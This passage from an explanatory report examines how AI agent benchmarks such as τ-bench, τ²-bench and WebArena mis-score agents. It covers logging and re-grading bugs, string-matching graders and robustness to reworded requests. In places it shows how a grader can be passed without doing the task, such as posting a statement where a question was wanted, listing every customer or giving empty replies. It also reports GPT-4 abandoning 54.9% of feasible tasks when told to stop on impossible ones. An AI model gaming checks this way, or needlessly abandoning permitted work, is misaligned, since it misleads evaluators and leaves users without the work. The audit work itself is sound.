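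Cutting the reference actions off the end of each log misses some of them. When the Generalist transfers a customer to a human, the grader runs immediately and the harness adds its closing message afterwards, which leaves the copied actions in the middle of the log. Liu's first analysis looked for them only at the end and wrongly counted 73 graded Generalist conversations as ungraded. Liu posted a correction in November 2026, and the 51% above is the corrected figure.

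### HAL's disclosures in October 2026

Liu reported the ungraded conversations and the copied actions to HAL on September 3, 2026, along with an error in the cost figures. HAL's software logged some model calls at two levels and added up both. For example, the results page listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 at $149.98, although it had cost $74.99. The doubling affected only some runs, so it also distorted cost comparisons.

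On October 7, a HAL maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three errors on its own archive. HAL had added notices dated October 5 to the leaderboard. On the airline page, it now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. In another notice, it tells users to remove the reference actions before treating a log as the agent's behaviour, and warns that some of these actions are in the middle of the log. In a third, it explains the double counting.

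As of November 3, HAL had not changed the published numbers or the archived logs, or recalculated the costs, and its code repository had been closed to changes since July. Anyone who downloaded the logs before October, or copied a score into a paper, would not see the notices. Liu also reported the cause of the copied actions to τ-bench's maintainers, who had not replied by November 3. Publishing each score with the share of conversations that were graded would have exposed the largest of these errors much earlier.

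### Changing the answers and the grader: τ²-bench

Correcting a benchmark can also change its scores. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, came out in June 2025, according to Barres, one of its authors. It added a telecom domain in which both the customer and the agent have tools, as in real technical support, where both have to act (the paper *MUA-RL* (2025) describes it briefly). Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) added a banking domain in March, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in a large collection of documents.

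HAL warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or description. The cleaned set keeps the other 26, and its *Benchmark* page explains why HAL excluded the rest. Some answer keys required cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that correctly refused would fail. Others contained the wrong passenger details, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed. HAL does not list tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing among its reasons for exclusion, so the cleaned set may still contain some.

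Reading the original paper carefully was not enough to find these faults. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verified answers because Yao and colleagues had described checking the answers by hand.

Sierra, the company that develops the benchmark, announced an extended version, τ³-bench, in March 2026 and said it included fixes from the community. The project's description, *tau2 bench*, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. They remove incorrect expected actions, clarify ambiguous instructions and correct impossible constraints.

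Such fixes make new results more accurate, but old results on the same leaderboard were graded against the old answers. τ²-bench offers a command that re-grades stored conversations with the current software, which is much cheaper than rerunning every agent. Liu tested the command on public files with four versions of the software and found that re-grading can change the ranking even when it works properly.

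#### Airline and banking

Release 1.0.0 of the software substantially changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The release notes listed the fixes but included no warning that old and new scores were not comparable. When Liu re-graded 800 conversations from four older files, 77 verdicts changed, some to fail and others to pass. The models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

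The new verdicts may be wrong for old conversations. If a fix also clarified what the simulated customer wants, the stored conversation still follows the earlier instructions, so the agent could fail for not doing something the customer never requested.

The banking change was better documented. Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading code. According to the release notes, banking scores from before and after were not comparable, and scores would almost always rise, with one corrected answer as the possible exception. Liu compared the same conversations under both versions and found that no pass had become a fail. All the changes came from the grading code, not the tasks, so the old code had been failing runs that deserved to pass.

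Even these one-way corrections changed the leaderboard, because some models had lost more than others. Among the 17 official submissions, 4 of the 136 pairs switched order, and Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The project published the scores from before and after the corrections.

Faulty grading can also affect training, because in reinforcement learning a false fail trains a model to avoid something it did correctly. In *SENTINEL*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way on banking tasks and reported fixing grading defects in the benchmark for their experiments.

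#### A misread agent name in telecom

The telecom scores changed because of a bug in the re-grading command. Some telecom runs use a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's tools itself. The command has to provide those tools to replay such a run. It detects solo mode by checking for one particular agent name.

Four files in the project's repository came from a closely related solo agent with a different name. The command did not recognise them as solo runs, so it built an environment without the customer's tools. Every replayed call to one of those tools returned a "not found" message. Since release 1.0.1, the command has printed a warning for each such call and continued, so it graded a database without the changes from those calls.

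The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. The agents' actions had not changed, and the command still finished normally and reported a score. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms that the name check caused the drop.

As with the parser mismatch in BFCL, the software lost valid tool calls and returned an ordinary-looking result. Here, however, the original runs had worked, and an evaluator would have introduced the error by re-grading old files to make a comparison fairer.

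An outside contributor has written a fix for the name check. Another proposed change would report how many replayed calls gave a different result than the original and optionally stop if there were too many. As of November 3, 2026, neither was part of the software, and the maintainers had not replied to Liu's report. Release 2.0.0 puts results from the 1.x and 2.0 releases on separate leaderboard tabs, with a warning that they are not comparable.

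A banking score also depends on the agent's search tools, so the release number is not enough to identify it. By default, the agent in the Inspect Evals version searches the bank's documents with grep, a simple text-search program, while the official leaderboard uses a fuller set of search tools. The documentation warns that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

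## Matched answer strings and tasks generated from templates: WebArena and desktop benchmarks

WebArena's graders search for stored pieces of text in an agent's answers and on the web pages it changes, which leads them to accept some wrong results and reject some correct ones. Zhu and colleagues estimated that the benchmark overstates agents' performance by 5.2%. Two later audits looked only at runs that WebArena and similar benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that graders had wrongly rejected about one in ten of them. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, so its scores are less precise than scores from 812 independent tasks would be.

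### How WebArena grades a web task

Each WebArena task is a written request that an agent has to carry out on a copy of a real kind of website, such as an online shop, a forum or the code-hosting site GitLab. Zhou and colleagues use four kinds of check:

| Request | Check | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Name the customer with the most cancellations | Exact match | The answer is "Samantha Jones" and nothing else |
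| Find the name and email that go with a phone number | Required phrases | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| Compare walking and driving times between two places | Fuzzy match | GPT-4 judges that the answer agrees with "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min" |
| Post a question asking whether I need a car in NYC | Page state | The newest post's address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC" |

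For the page-state check, a short program finds the relevant content on the website and applies one of the two string checks to it. Unlike τ-bench, which compares the whole database, WebArena checks only the place where the change should appear, so an agent that posts the question and also deletes someone else's post would still pass.

Some WebArena requests are impossible, such as finding a shop's phone number when the site doesn't give one, and the expected answer is "N/A". Judging by the success rates Zhou and colleagues report, there are 36 such tasks, or 4.4% of the total. Zhu and colleagues found that the LLM judge accepts an empty reply on these tasks, so an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of the benchmark. By comparison, text-bison-001, one of the models Zhou and colleagues originally tested, scored 5.05%.

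The impossible tasks also made scores depend on a line in the agent's prompt. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to stop on tasks it judged impossible, its success on impossible tasks rose from 44% to 78%. But it also stopped on 54.9% of the feasible tasks, and its overall score fell from 14.41% to 11.70%.

### A wrong answer that passes and a right answer that fails

Suppose an agent handles the NYC request by posting "I just bought a car in NYC" in the right section of the forum. The run passes because the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC", even though the agent hasn't asked anything. An agent could also satisfy the required-phrase check for Sean Miller by listing every customer's name and email, much as reciting the database works on τ-bench.

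The fuzzy check can also pass wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues describe a task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53, and the judge accepted it. Zhou and colleagues had reported nearly perfect accuracy for their judge.

A false fail can occur on a task that asks for the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. *WebArena-Verified*, ServiceNow's documentation for a corrected version of the benchmark, shows an answer with the right numbers that abbreviates two of the months to "Jan" and "Feb". A grader that searches for full month names would reject this answer because "Jan" does not contain "January". The corrected version expands the abbreviations before comparing, so the answer passes.

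As with the lamp refund, the request doesn't specify a format. *WebChoreArena* (2025) says that WebArena's vague instructions often lead to reasonable answers being marked as failures. Its set of longer tasks on the same websites was partly a response to this problem.

### Where the 5.2% estimate comes from

Zhu and colleagues give different estimates of the error. Their introduction puts the overestimate at 5.2% and attributes it to string matching. Their results section gives a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attributes it to both string matching and the LLM judge. Co-author Daniel Kang's blog post *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives "1.6-5.2% misestimation" and cites the same two causes.

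The method behind the 5.2% figure is hard to check. The paper describes its experiment designs in case studies, and the one on WebArena explains the faults and gives the 63-minute example, but doesn't state which agent was used, how many runs there were or how the figure was produced. The figure is best read as a rough indication that false passes matter.

It also covers only one direction of error. On their checklist, Zhu and colleagues gave WebArena full marks for accepting equivalent answers, because it expects answers in a standardized format. But in their case study they write that its exact matching cannot handle alternative expressions, the fault that later audits repeatedly found.

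### Auditing the recorded failures

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, reviewed each agent's actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

| Benchmark | Runs | Grader rejected a success | Task was broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
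|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (enterprise software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 | 15.3% |

All five WebArena errors came from string matching. In one, the agent had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. OSWorld's graders, which inspect files and settings, missed valid solutions their developers had not anticipated. One OSWorld task was impossible because it required the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery data. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search-engine errors and CAPTCHAs.

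WorkArena's grader checks individual fields in database records, which may explain why reviewers found no errors in its 24 runs. With so few runs, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. WebArena's could be between 10% and 42%. The overall error rate is 15.3%, with a 95% interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, but it depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 shared runs, the two human groups judged 20.2% and 13.5% of the verdicts wrong, and the two models judged 13.5% and 7.7% wrong.

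Broken tasks can have a much larger effect on part of a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section no longer worked because live websites had changed. They say this understated the Chrome score of UI-TARS, an open-source agent, by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, that figure is right only if the agent would have solved all 13 broken tasks.

#### Why the two findings are compatible

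Zhu and colleagues say that WebArena's scores are too high, and Dong and colleagues found successes that benchmarks had scored as failures. Both can be true, because Dong and colleagues sampled only runs scored as failures and so could not measure how many passes were undeserved. They acknowledge this and leave the audit of passes to others.

Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and the grader passes 400. If 5.2 points of that score are undeserved, 52 of the passes are false. If the grader wrongly rejected 10.7% of the 600 recorded failures, about 64 of them were successes. The agent really completed

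400 − 52 + 64 = 412 tasks.

The score of 40% would be only about one point too low, even though 116 verdicts were wrong. This is not a corrected WebArena score, because the two rates come from different agents and different sets of benchmarks, but it shows that a nearly accurate total can hide many errors. The errors might not cancel out for an agent that writes its answers differently.

The example leaves out the 4.7% of failures caused by broken tasks. Counting them as successes would be wrong because nobody knows whether the agents would have succeeded if the tasks had worked.

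#### A full review of one model's failures

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review every recorded failure of GPT-5.5 on 165 tasks from WebArena. The model ran in four setups, all with a module that summarised its progress after each action. Two setups also gave it written guidance on how to carry out similar tasks.

| Setup | Action limit | Passed by the grader | Passed after review | Gain |
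|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 15 | 49 | 58 | 5.5 points |
| Memory and guidance | 15 | 49 | 61 | 7.3 points |
| Memory only | 25 | 43 | 57 | 8.5 points |
| Memory and guidance | 25 | 51 | 63 | 7.3 points |

The reviewers overturned 47 of the 468 recorded failures, or 10.0%, close to the 10.7% in the audit by Dong and colleagues. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, a different order where the request didn't specify one, and completed changes that the grader had missed.

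The corrections also affected comparisons between setups. In the grader's original scores, the memory-only agent completed six fewer tasks with a limit of 25 actions than with a limit of 15. After the review, the difference was one task. A developer using the original scores might have concluded that longer runs were harmful. However, the agent attempted each task only once per setup, so chance could also explain a difference of six.

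Some cases are harder to judge. In one run, GPT-5.5 correctly worked out a driving time of about three hours and 24 minutes but wrote its final action in an invalid format. Gan and colleagues describe this as successful browsing with a mismatch over how to stop. A developer whose software needs a valid final action might reasonably call it a failure.

The reviewers did not check the runs that the grader had passed, so their corrections could only raise a score. The corrected figures are therefore not true success rates either.

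### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified* (El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025) re-audited all 812 tasks. The researchers kept the websites but clarified ambiguous requests, corrected faulty checks and replaced the graders.

An agent now has to return a JSON object that states what kind of work it did (retrieving data, changing something or navigating), whether it succeeded, and any data it found. The grader converts dates, currencies and similar values to a standard form before comparing them. It also checks what the agent did against a log of the browser's network requests. The new version uses neither substring matching nor an LLM judge.

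These changes remove some false passes as well as false fails. ServiceNow gives the example of an agent that has to retrieve data but only opens the page where it appears. The original grader passed this run because it checked only the page. The new grader fails it because the agent reports that it navigated rather than retrieved data. Specific error codes have also replaced the catch-all "N/A", and an empty reply is no longer a valid answer.

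El hattami and colleagues report a reduction in false fails of about 11% for the baseline agent they tested. It is unclear from their abstract whether this is a relative reduction or a drop in percentage points. The figure also differs from the change in the agent's score, because removing false fails raises the score while removing false passes lowers it.

The stricter format could create new false failures, for instance when an agent finds the right data but labels its work as navigation. ServiceNow argues, plausibly, that modern models rarely struggle to write valid JSON, but an agent must also choose the right label.

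The network log causes a different problem, because an agent that uses a website's programming interface instead of a browser doesn't produce the browser requests that the grader checks for. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares such an agent with one that uses a browser. To grade both, it combines the clarified task requests with some of WebArena's original outcome checks, and its main evaluation uses 581 tasks.

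Scores from "WebArena" therefore come from different tests. *Web$hell* (2026) covers 789 of the verified tasks, because its researchers could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses the original benchmark's tasks and grades written answers by majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. The "Hard" subset of WebArena Verified also grew from 137 tasks in the paper's abstract to 258 in ServiceNow's software release.

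ServiceNow's software makes such differences easier to trace. Each result file records the version number and a checksum for both the grading code and the tasks, so a reader can tell whether two scores came from the same test. Developers can also use the saved network logs to re-grade old runs without restarting the websites.

### Why 812 tasks count as fewer

WebArena has about 3.4 tasks per template, and tasks from the same template aren't independent, even with better grading. For example, "Fork metaseq" and "Fork all repos from Facebook" share a template, and an agent that cannot find GitLab's fork button, which makes the user's own copy of a repository, will fail both.

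Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household. They correct for it with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of tasks per template and *r* is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same template. If *r* is 0, knowing one result doesn't help to predict the other. If *r* is 1, tasks from the same template always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise score.

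With *m* = 812/241 = 3.37 and an illustrative *r* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.5 = 2.18, and the effective sample size is 812/2.18, or about 372. The table shows other illustrative values, with the 95% margin of error for a score near 50%:

| *r* (illustrative) | Design effect | Effective number of tasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 812 | ±3.4 points |
| 0.2 | 1.47 | 551 | ±4.2 points |
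| 0.5 | 2.18 | 372 | ±5.1 points |
| 1 | 3.37 | 241 | ±6.3 points |

The formula assumes that all templates have the same number of tasks. If some have many more than others, the effective number is lower still.

The correction matters most when a benchmark generates many tasks from few templates. Steel.dev's *WorkArena*, a leaderboard page, lists 19,912 task instances drawn from 33 basic tasks. With *r* = 0.5, their effective sample size would be about 66. Generating more instances from the same templates would barely raise that number, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of templates divided by *r*.

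The correction applies when people use the score to measure how well an agent handles web tasks in general and treat the templates as a sample of what users might ask. A company that only wants to know how well an agent handles those 33 tasks learns more from each extra instance.

Generated tasks may duplicate one another. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive agents, audited its own generator before finalizing its task set and found that eight random seeds had produced only five distinct problems across 40 files.

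### Results by template

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that *r* is well above 0 but below 1. GPT-4's score of 14.41% corresponds to 117 solved tasks, which came from at most 61 templates. If tasks succeeded independently and every template had the average number of tasks, the successes would have been spread over about 98 templates. But GPT-4 solved every task in only four of the 61 templates, and often solved just one task in a template. Tasks from the same template can differ in difficulty. For example, forking all of a company's repositories takes many more steps than forking one.

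The often-quoted human score on WebArena, 78.24%, comes from a different sample of tasks than agents' scores do. Five students attempted one task from each of 170 templates, so every template counted equally, whereas templates with more tasks count for more in an agent's score. The human score also has a margin of error of about six points, so an agent that scores a few points lower is not clearly worse than the students.

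WebArena Verified addresses the weighting by also reporting a macro average, the average of the success rates on each template. If an agent passes all ten tasks from one template and fails the only task from another, its ordinary score is 91%, but its macro average is 50%. El hattami and colleagues also report 95% confidence intervals, which earlier WebArena results often lacked.

Neither change shows whether an agent can handle a new kind of request. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) uses WebArena as a case study of how developers can take shortcuts, even unintentionally, when a benchmark has no suitable held-out tasks. The paper argues that the choice of held-out tasks should depend on how general an agent is meant to be. Changing the repository name in a familiar request is a weak test of an agent meant to handle unfamiliar web tasks.

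*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), a study of a shared memory for agents, shows a weakness of splitting a benchmark by task. The study filled the memory using a training set of 724 WebArena tasks and tested on the other 88, with the same distribution of requests in both sets. Because the training set held 89% of the tasks, most test tasks from templates with several tasks probably had at least one training task from the same template. An improvement on the 88 test tasks could therefore come from recalling a nearly identical procedure. Testing whether the memory helps with new kinds of requests would require keeping every task from the tested templates out of it.

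## Fixed requests and familiar tool sequences: what happens when they are varied

One email assistant's success rate on a set of conversations fell from 52% to 30% when users made their requests indirectly, mainly because the agent left out required tool calls. In the rewording study on BFCL, by contrast, most errors were argument values that were not on the grader's lists. Leaving out a call is a change in the agent's behaviour, so the question for the email assistant is whether the indirect requests still asked for the same thing.

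### Email requests in 14 wordings

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested email assistants on three benchmarks. In EnronQA, the assistant answers questions about a person's email archive using emails that a search program finds. ToolTalk has 50 conversations, and its grader compares the agent's calls with a reference. The third benchmark is the 90 email tasks in WorkBench, which uses state matching.

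A language model rewrote each request in ten styles, in five pairs: direct or indirect, formal or casual, concise or verbose, calm or emotional, and grammatical or ungrammatical. A rule-based program produced four more versions, one each with grammatical features of Indian, Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. It used as many of these features as it could, so the dialect versions are a deliberate worst case. Automatic checks then tested for missing numbers and changes of meaning.

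These are some of the results for gpt-5.6-terra, with changes in percentage points:

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (score) | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Direct | +0.3 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| Concise | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
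| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |

Indirect wording was the only style that significantly lowered all three scores. Formal wording lowered the scores on both agent benchmarks but made little difference on EnronQA, where the assistant only has to answer a question.

The smaller score changes are less certain, because Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons for this model without correcting for their number, and about two could look significant by chance. The concise rewrites, meant as a harmless control, lowered the ToolTalk score by nine points. The ToolTalk losses for indirect and formal wording are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction, but the two WorkBench losses are not.

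GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6 also scored lower on ToolTalk with indirect requests, losing 19.7 and 14.3 points respectively. With those requests, gpt-5.6-terra's lead over Kimi shrank from about 13 points to about 5, so testing only one wording can also misrepresent the gap between two models.

#### Missing actions

On ToolTalk, the share of required calls that gpt-5.6-terra made fell by 11.3 points when requests were phrased indirectly and by 10.3 when they were phrased formally. The rate of calls that matched nothing in the reference did not change significantly. That rate should have risen if the agent had made the right calls with unexpected spellings, so the grader's strictness is unlikely to explain the drop.

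On WorkBench, the two styles caused different failures. With formal requests, the share of tasks on which the agent made no calls rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, about as much as accuracy fell. With indirect requests, the agent nearly always made some calls, but they matched the reference less well.

The search program caused a separate problem on EnronQA. Verbose requests lowered gpt-5.6-terra's score by 26 points when the assistant used BM25, a program that matches words, because the padding pushed the relevant email out of the top five results. With SPLADE, a trained search model, the same requests lowered the score by three points. An evaluator who saw only the drop with BM25 could easily blame the language model for a weakness in the search.

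#### Did the rewrites keep the task the same?

The 10.7-point loss on WorkBench's indirect requests may not come from the indirect wording. Only 64 of the 90 rewrites passed the checks, and most of the other 26 failed because they no longer asked for the same thing. Rewrites that hid the requested operation often also lost the detail that identified the email. The results table still lists 90 tasks for this condition, so the rejected rewrites may have been included in the test. If they were, they could account for the whole loss, which is equivalent to about ten tasks.

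The formal rewrites passed the checks far more often, but the instructions for producing them fit EnronQA better than WorkBench. They describe the input as a question about an email and suggest openings such as "I wanted to check...", whereas WorkBench's requests are commands. A command to delete an email could become something closer to a request for confirmation. The judge was also told to check whether both versions request the same information, which is a poor test of whether they request the same action. Some of the runs without tool calls may therefore have been reasonable responses to an altered request.

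### "Write" and "discuss"

A single verb in a request can determine whether a model calls a tool or answers in text. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, gave Qwen3-8B programming tasks and changed only the verb. The model began its reply with the marker that opens a tool call when the task used a verb such as "write" or "build", but with ordinary text when the verb was "discuss" or "explore".

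The researchers kept only pairs in which the swap changed the decision, because they wanted to study what happens inside the model. The switch therefore occurs in all 500 pairs by design, so the result doesn't measure how often changing one verb would change a model's behaviour in normal use.

They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between "write" and "discuss" requests, at one layer of the network. Adding this difference made the model call a tool on every held-out "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped every call on the "write" requests. They also tested 200 points in τ²-bench telecom conversations where the model would normally have answered in text. Adding the difference produced a tool call at 70% of them, while a random adjustment of the same size produced none.

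These results show that the model has an internal state that strongly influences whether it acts. They don't show that the model is fragile, because the two verbs mean different things. Gong and colleagues describe verbs like "discuss" as requests for a textual response, and a programmer whose manager asks to discuss a function would likewise be wrong to write it instead.

A useful test is whether a competent human assistant would do the same thing in both cases. Take four invented versions of an email request:

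| Request | What a human assistant would do |
|---|---|
| "Forward the budget to Priya." | Forward it |
| "Could you please forward the budget to Priya?" | Forward it |
| "Priya still doesn't have the budget." | Probably forward it, or offer to |
| "Let's discuss forwarding the budget to Priya." | Talk about it first |

An agent that forwards the budget after the first request but not the second has a real weakness, and a benchmark that uses only the first wording will not detect it. Whether to act on the third request is a matter of judgement, since an assistant that acts on every hint will sometimes send unwanted emails. Changing course for the fourth is correct. Much of the loss with indirect requests on ToolTalk may also be a matter of judgement, so calling all of it spurious would be too harsh.

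The harness also influences whether a model calls a tool. When the researchers removed the part of Qwen3-8B's prompt that lays out the format of a tool call, the model almost stopped calling tools. When they kept only that part, it nearly always called one, whatever the verb.

### Robustness as a ratio

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn sensitivity to wording into a score. They run an agent on the original tasks and on reworded versions, then compute

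prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded tasks / accuracy on original tasks, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Environment robustness uses the same formula, but varies the tools instead of the request. For example, a field called `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`, and "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM". If the agent uses a renamed argument in a call, the software translates it back before running the tool, so the new name alone cannot cause a false failure.

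The study tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 26 τ-bench airline tasks that had no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. GPT-4o was used to write five new versions of each request, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of hurried users.

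Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to changes in the tools, but their robustness to reworded prompts varied widely. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because τ-bench leaves an agent few valid ways to proceed, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead it to a completely different web search. The newest models were generally a little more robust.

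Because the formula caps the score at 1, random losses lower the result but random gains cannot raise it past 1, so even an unaffected agent would average slightly less than 1. The ratio also penalises weak agents more heavily for the same drop in percentage points. An agent that falls from 20% to 10% scores 0.50, while one that falls from 90% to 80% scores 0.89.

Rewording can also make a task easier. One of the paper's sample questions is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. A reworded version names Paris directly, which removes the reasoning the original required. GAIA's grader requires an exact answer, apart from some differences in format, so if a rewording dropped an instruction about the answer's form, a correct answer could be marked wrong. The robustness score doesn't separate these effects from changes in the agent's behaviour.

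### Misleading tool names

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, compared many kinds of change on the same tasks. They took 199 single-turn tasks from five tool-use benchmarks, including BFCL, and applied 22 alterations to them. These fall into four groups: typos and paraphrases, extra or duplicate tools, misleading information about tools, and errors when a tool runs. The table gives results for five of the 21 models, with losses in percentage points and a margin of error of about seven points on each loss:

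| Model | Original accuracy | Typos and paraphrases | Extra or duplicate tools | Misleading tool information | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 70.9% | 4.9 | 15.7 | 32.6 | 27.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3% | 1.9 | 17.1 | 40.9 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4% | 2.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 37.7 |
| LoopTool-8B | 71.4% | 4.9 | 17.3 | 42.9 | 29.6 |
| LoopTool-32B | 77.9% | 3.4 | 12.0 | 50.9 | 39.6 |

No model lost more than five points, on average, from typos and paraphrases. The paraphrases kept commands as commands. For example, "Find the type of gene mutation" became "Identify the kind of gene mutation". The direct rewrites in the email study also did this and made little difference, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Changing the words seems to matter much less than obscuring what the user wants done.

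The small losses also fit the explanation for the BFCL rewording results. In *AgentRobustBench*, the paraphrasing instructions ruled out changes to names, numbers and dates, so the stored answers should still have matched the requests. The comparison is indirect, though, because only 32 of the 199 tasks come from BFCL and the models are different.

Misleading tool information caused the largest losses for most models, and larger models did not reliably handle it better. Models typically failed by choosing a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, although its description listed a higher cost. A 2024 paper on Hammer, a family of small function-calling models, had already reported that function names could mislead models. Hammer was trained on examples with random strings in place of the names, so it had to rely on the descriptions.

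Training on altered tasks also reduced the harm from misleading tool information in the newer study. A model with 3 billion parameters lost 45.0 points to such information after ordinary training but only 33.1 after training on altered tasks, while its accuracy on the original tasks stayed about the same. Training can therefore change at least part of the reliance on names.

However, some of these alterations also change the task. In one example, a user who wants to add a lunch to a calendar also asks for "a cost-effective option", and the agent has to choose between two similar tools. The original task didn't require comparing costs.

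Another example may score a correct choice as a failure. The original request asks for a type of gene mutation, and the correct tool is `mutation_type.find`. The altered version keeps the request but adds a second tool, `mut_type.find`, as the only answer scored as correct. Unless the descriptions clearly rule out the original tool, choosing it is still correct. Alterations with abbreviated names like this one consistently caused the largest losses within the group.

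The tool-error results also depend on what counts as success. The software replaces the result of the agent's first call with an error, and the agent passes if it then makes the correct call. Retrying makes sense after a timeout. But one of the errors is for invalid or expired login credentials, and an agent that reports this to the user instead of retrying gets no credit.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested tool errors and found that most models coped well, but their test was much milder than *AgentRobustBench*, where the agent sees an error after every first call. Their test triggered a fault on 20% of calls, and the published code retries each faulty call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in about 10% of these cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees an error on roughly 2% of all calls.

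### New tool sequences in τ²-bench

Benchmarks can also test too narrow a range of tasks. Many WebArena tasks share a template, and τ²-bench often requires similar sequences of tool calls. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this repetition to the way people write tasks. They usually think of a scenario first and then work out which calls it needs, so they don't deliberately explore the possible sequences.

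Their method, TASTE, works in the opposite direction:

1. A simple statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool on the basis of the previous two. A language model judges whether each sequence could occur in a realistic task. The statistical model then favours patterns from plausible sequences and avoids patterns from implausible ones.
2. A program groups 2,000 candidate sequences by similarity and picks a typical one from each group.
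3. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each sequence. Another agent has to solve the task with partial hints, which shows that a solution exists.
4. A language model makes the task harder without changing the sequence. The customer may become vague, give wrong information or demand something the policy forbids. The database may gain decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

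The resulting benchmark, τᶜ-bench, has as many tasks as τ²-bench in each of three domains, but its tool sequences are much more varied. The share of short tool combinations that are unique is up to 111% higher, depending on the domain.

Six models took both tests with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulated customer. The first figure in each cell is the success rate on a corrected version of τ²-bench, and the second is the rate on the new tasks:

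| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 → 0.34 | 0.88 → 0.44 | 0.90 → 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.72 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.54 | 0.81 → 0.72 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57 → 0.49 | 0.92 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.58 → 0.21 | 0.79 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.27 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.49 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.53 → 0.48 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.50 → 0.13 | 0.48 → 0.27 | 0.40 → 0.38 |

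Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same on the original airline tasks, but Claude scored 30 points higher on the new ones. With GPT-5.2 as the customer, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.82 to 0.94 across the three domains on the original tasks and 0.55 to 0.61 on the new ones. Keren and colleagues give the range for the new tasks as 0.28 to 0.61, but 0.28 is the rate for passing all three attempts at an airline task. The corresponding rate on the original tasks was 0.68, not 0.82.

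#### How much of the drop is added difficulty

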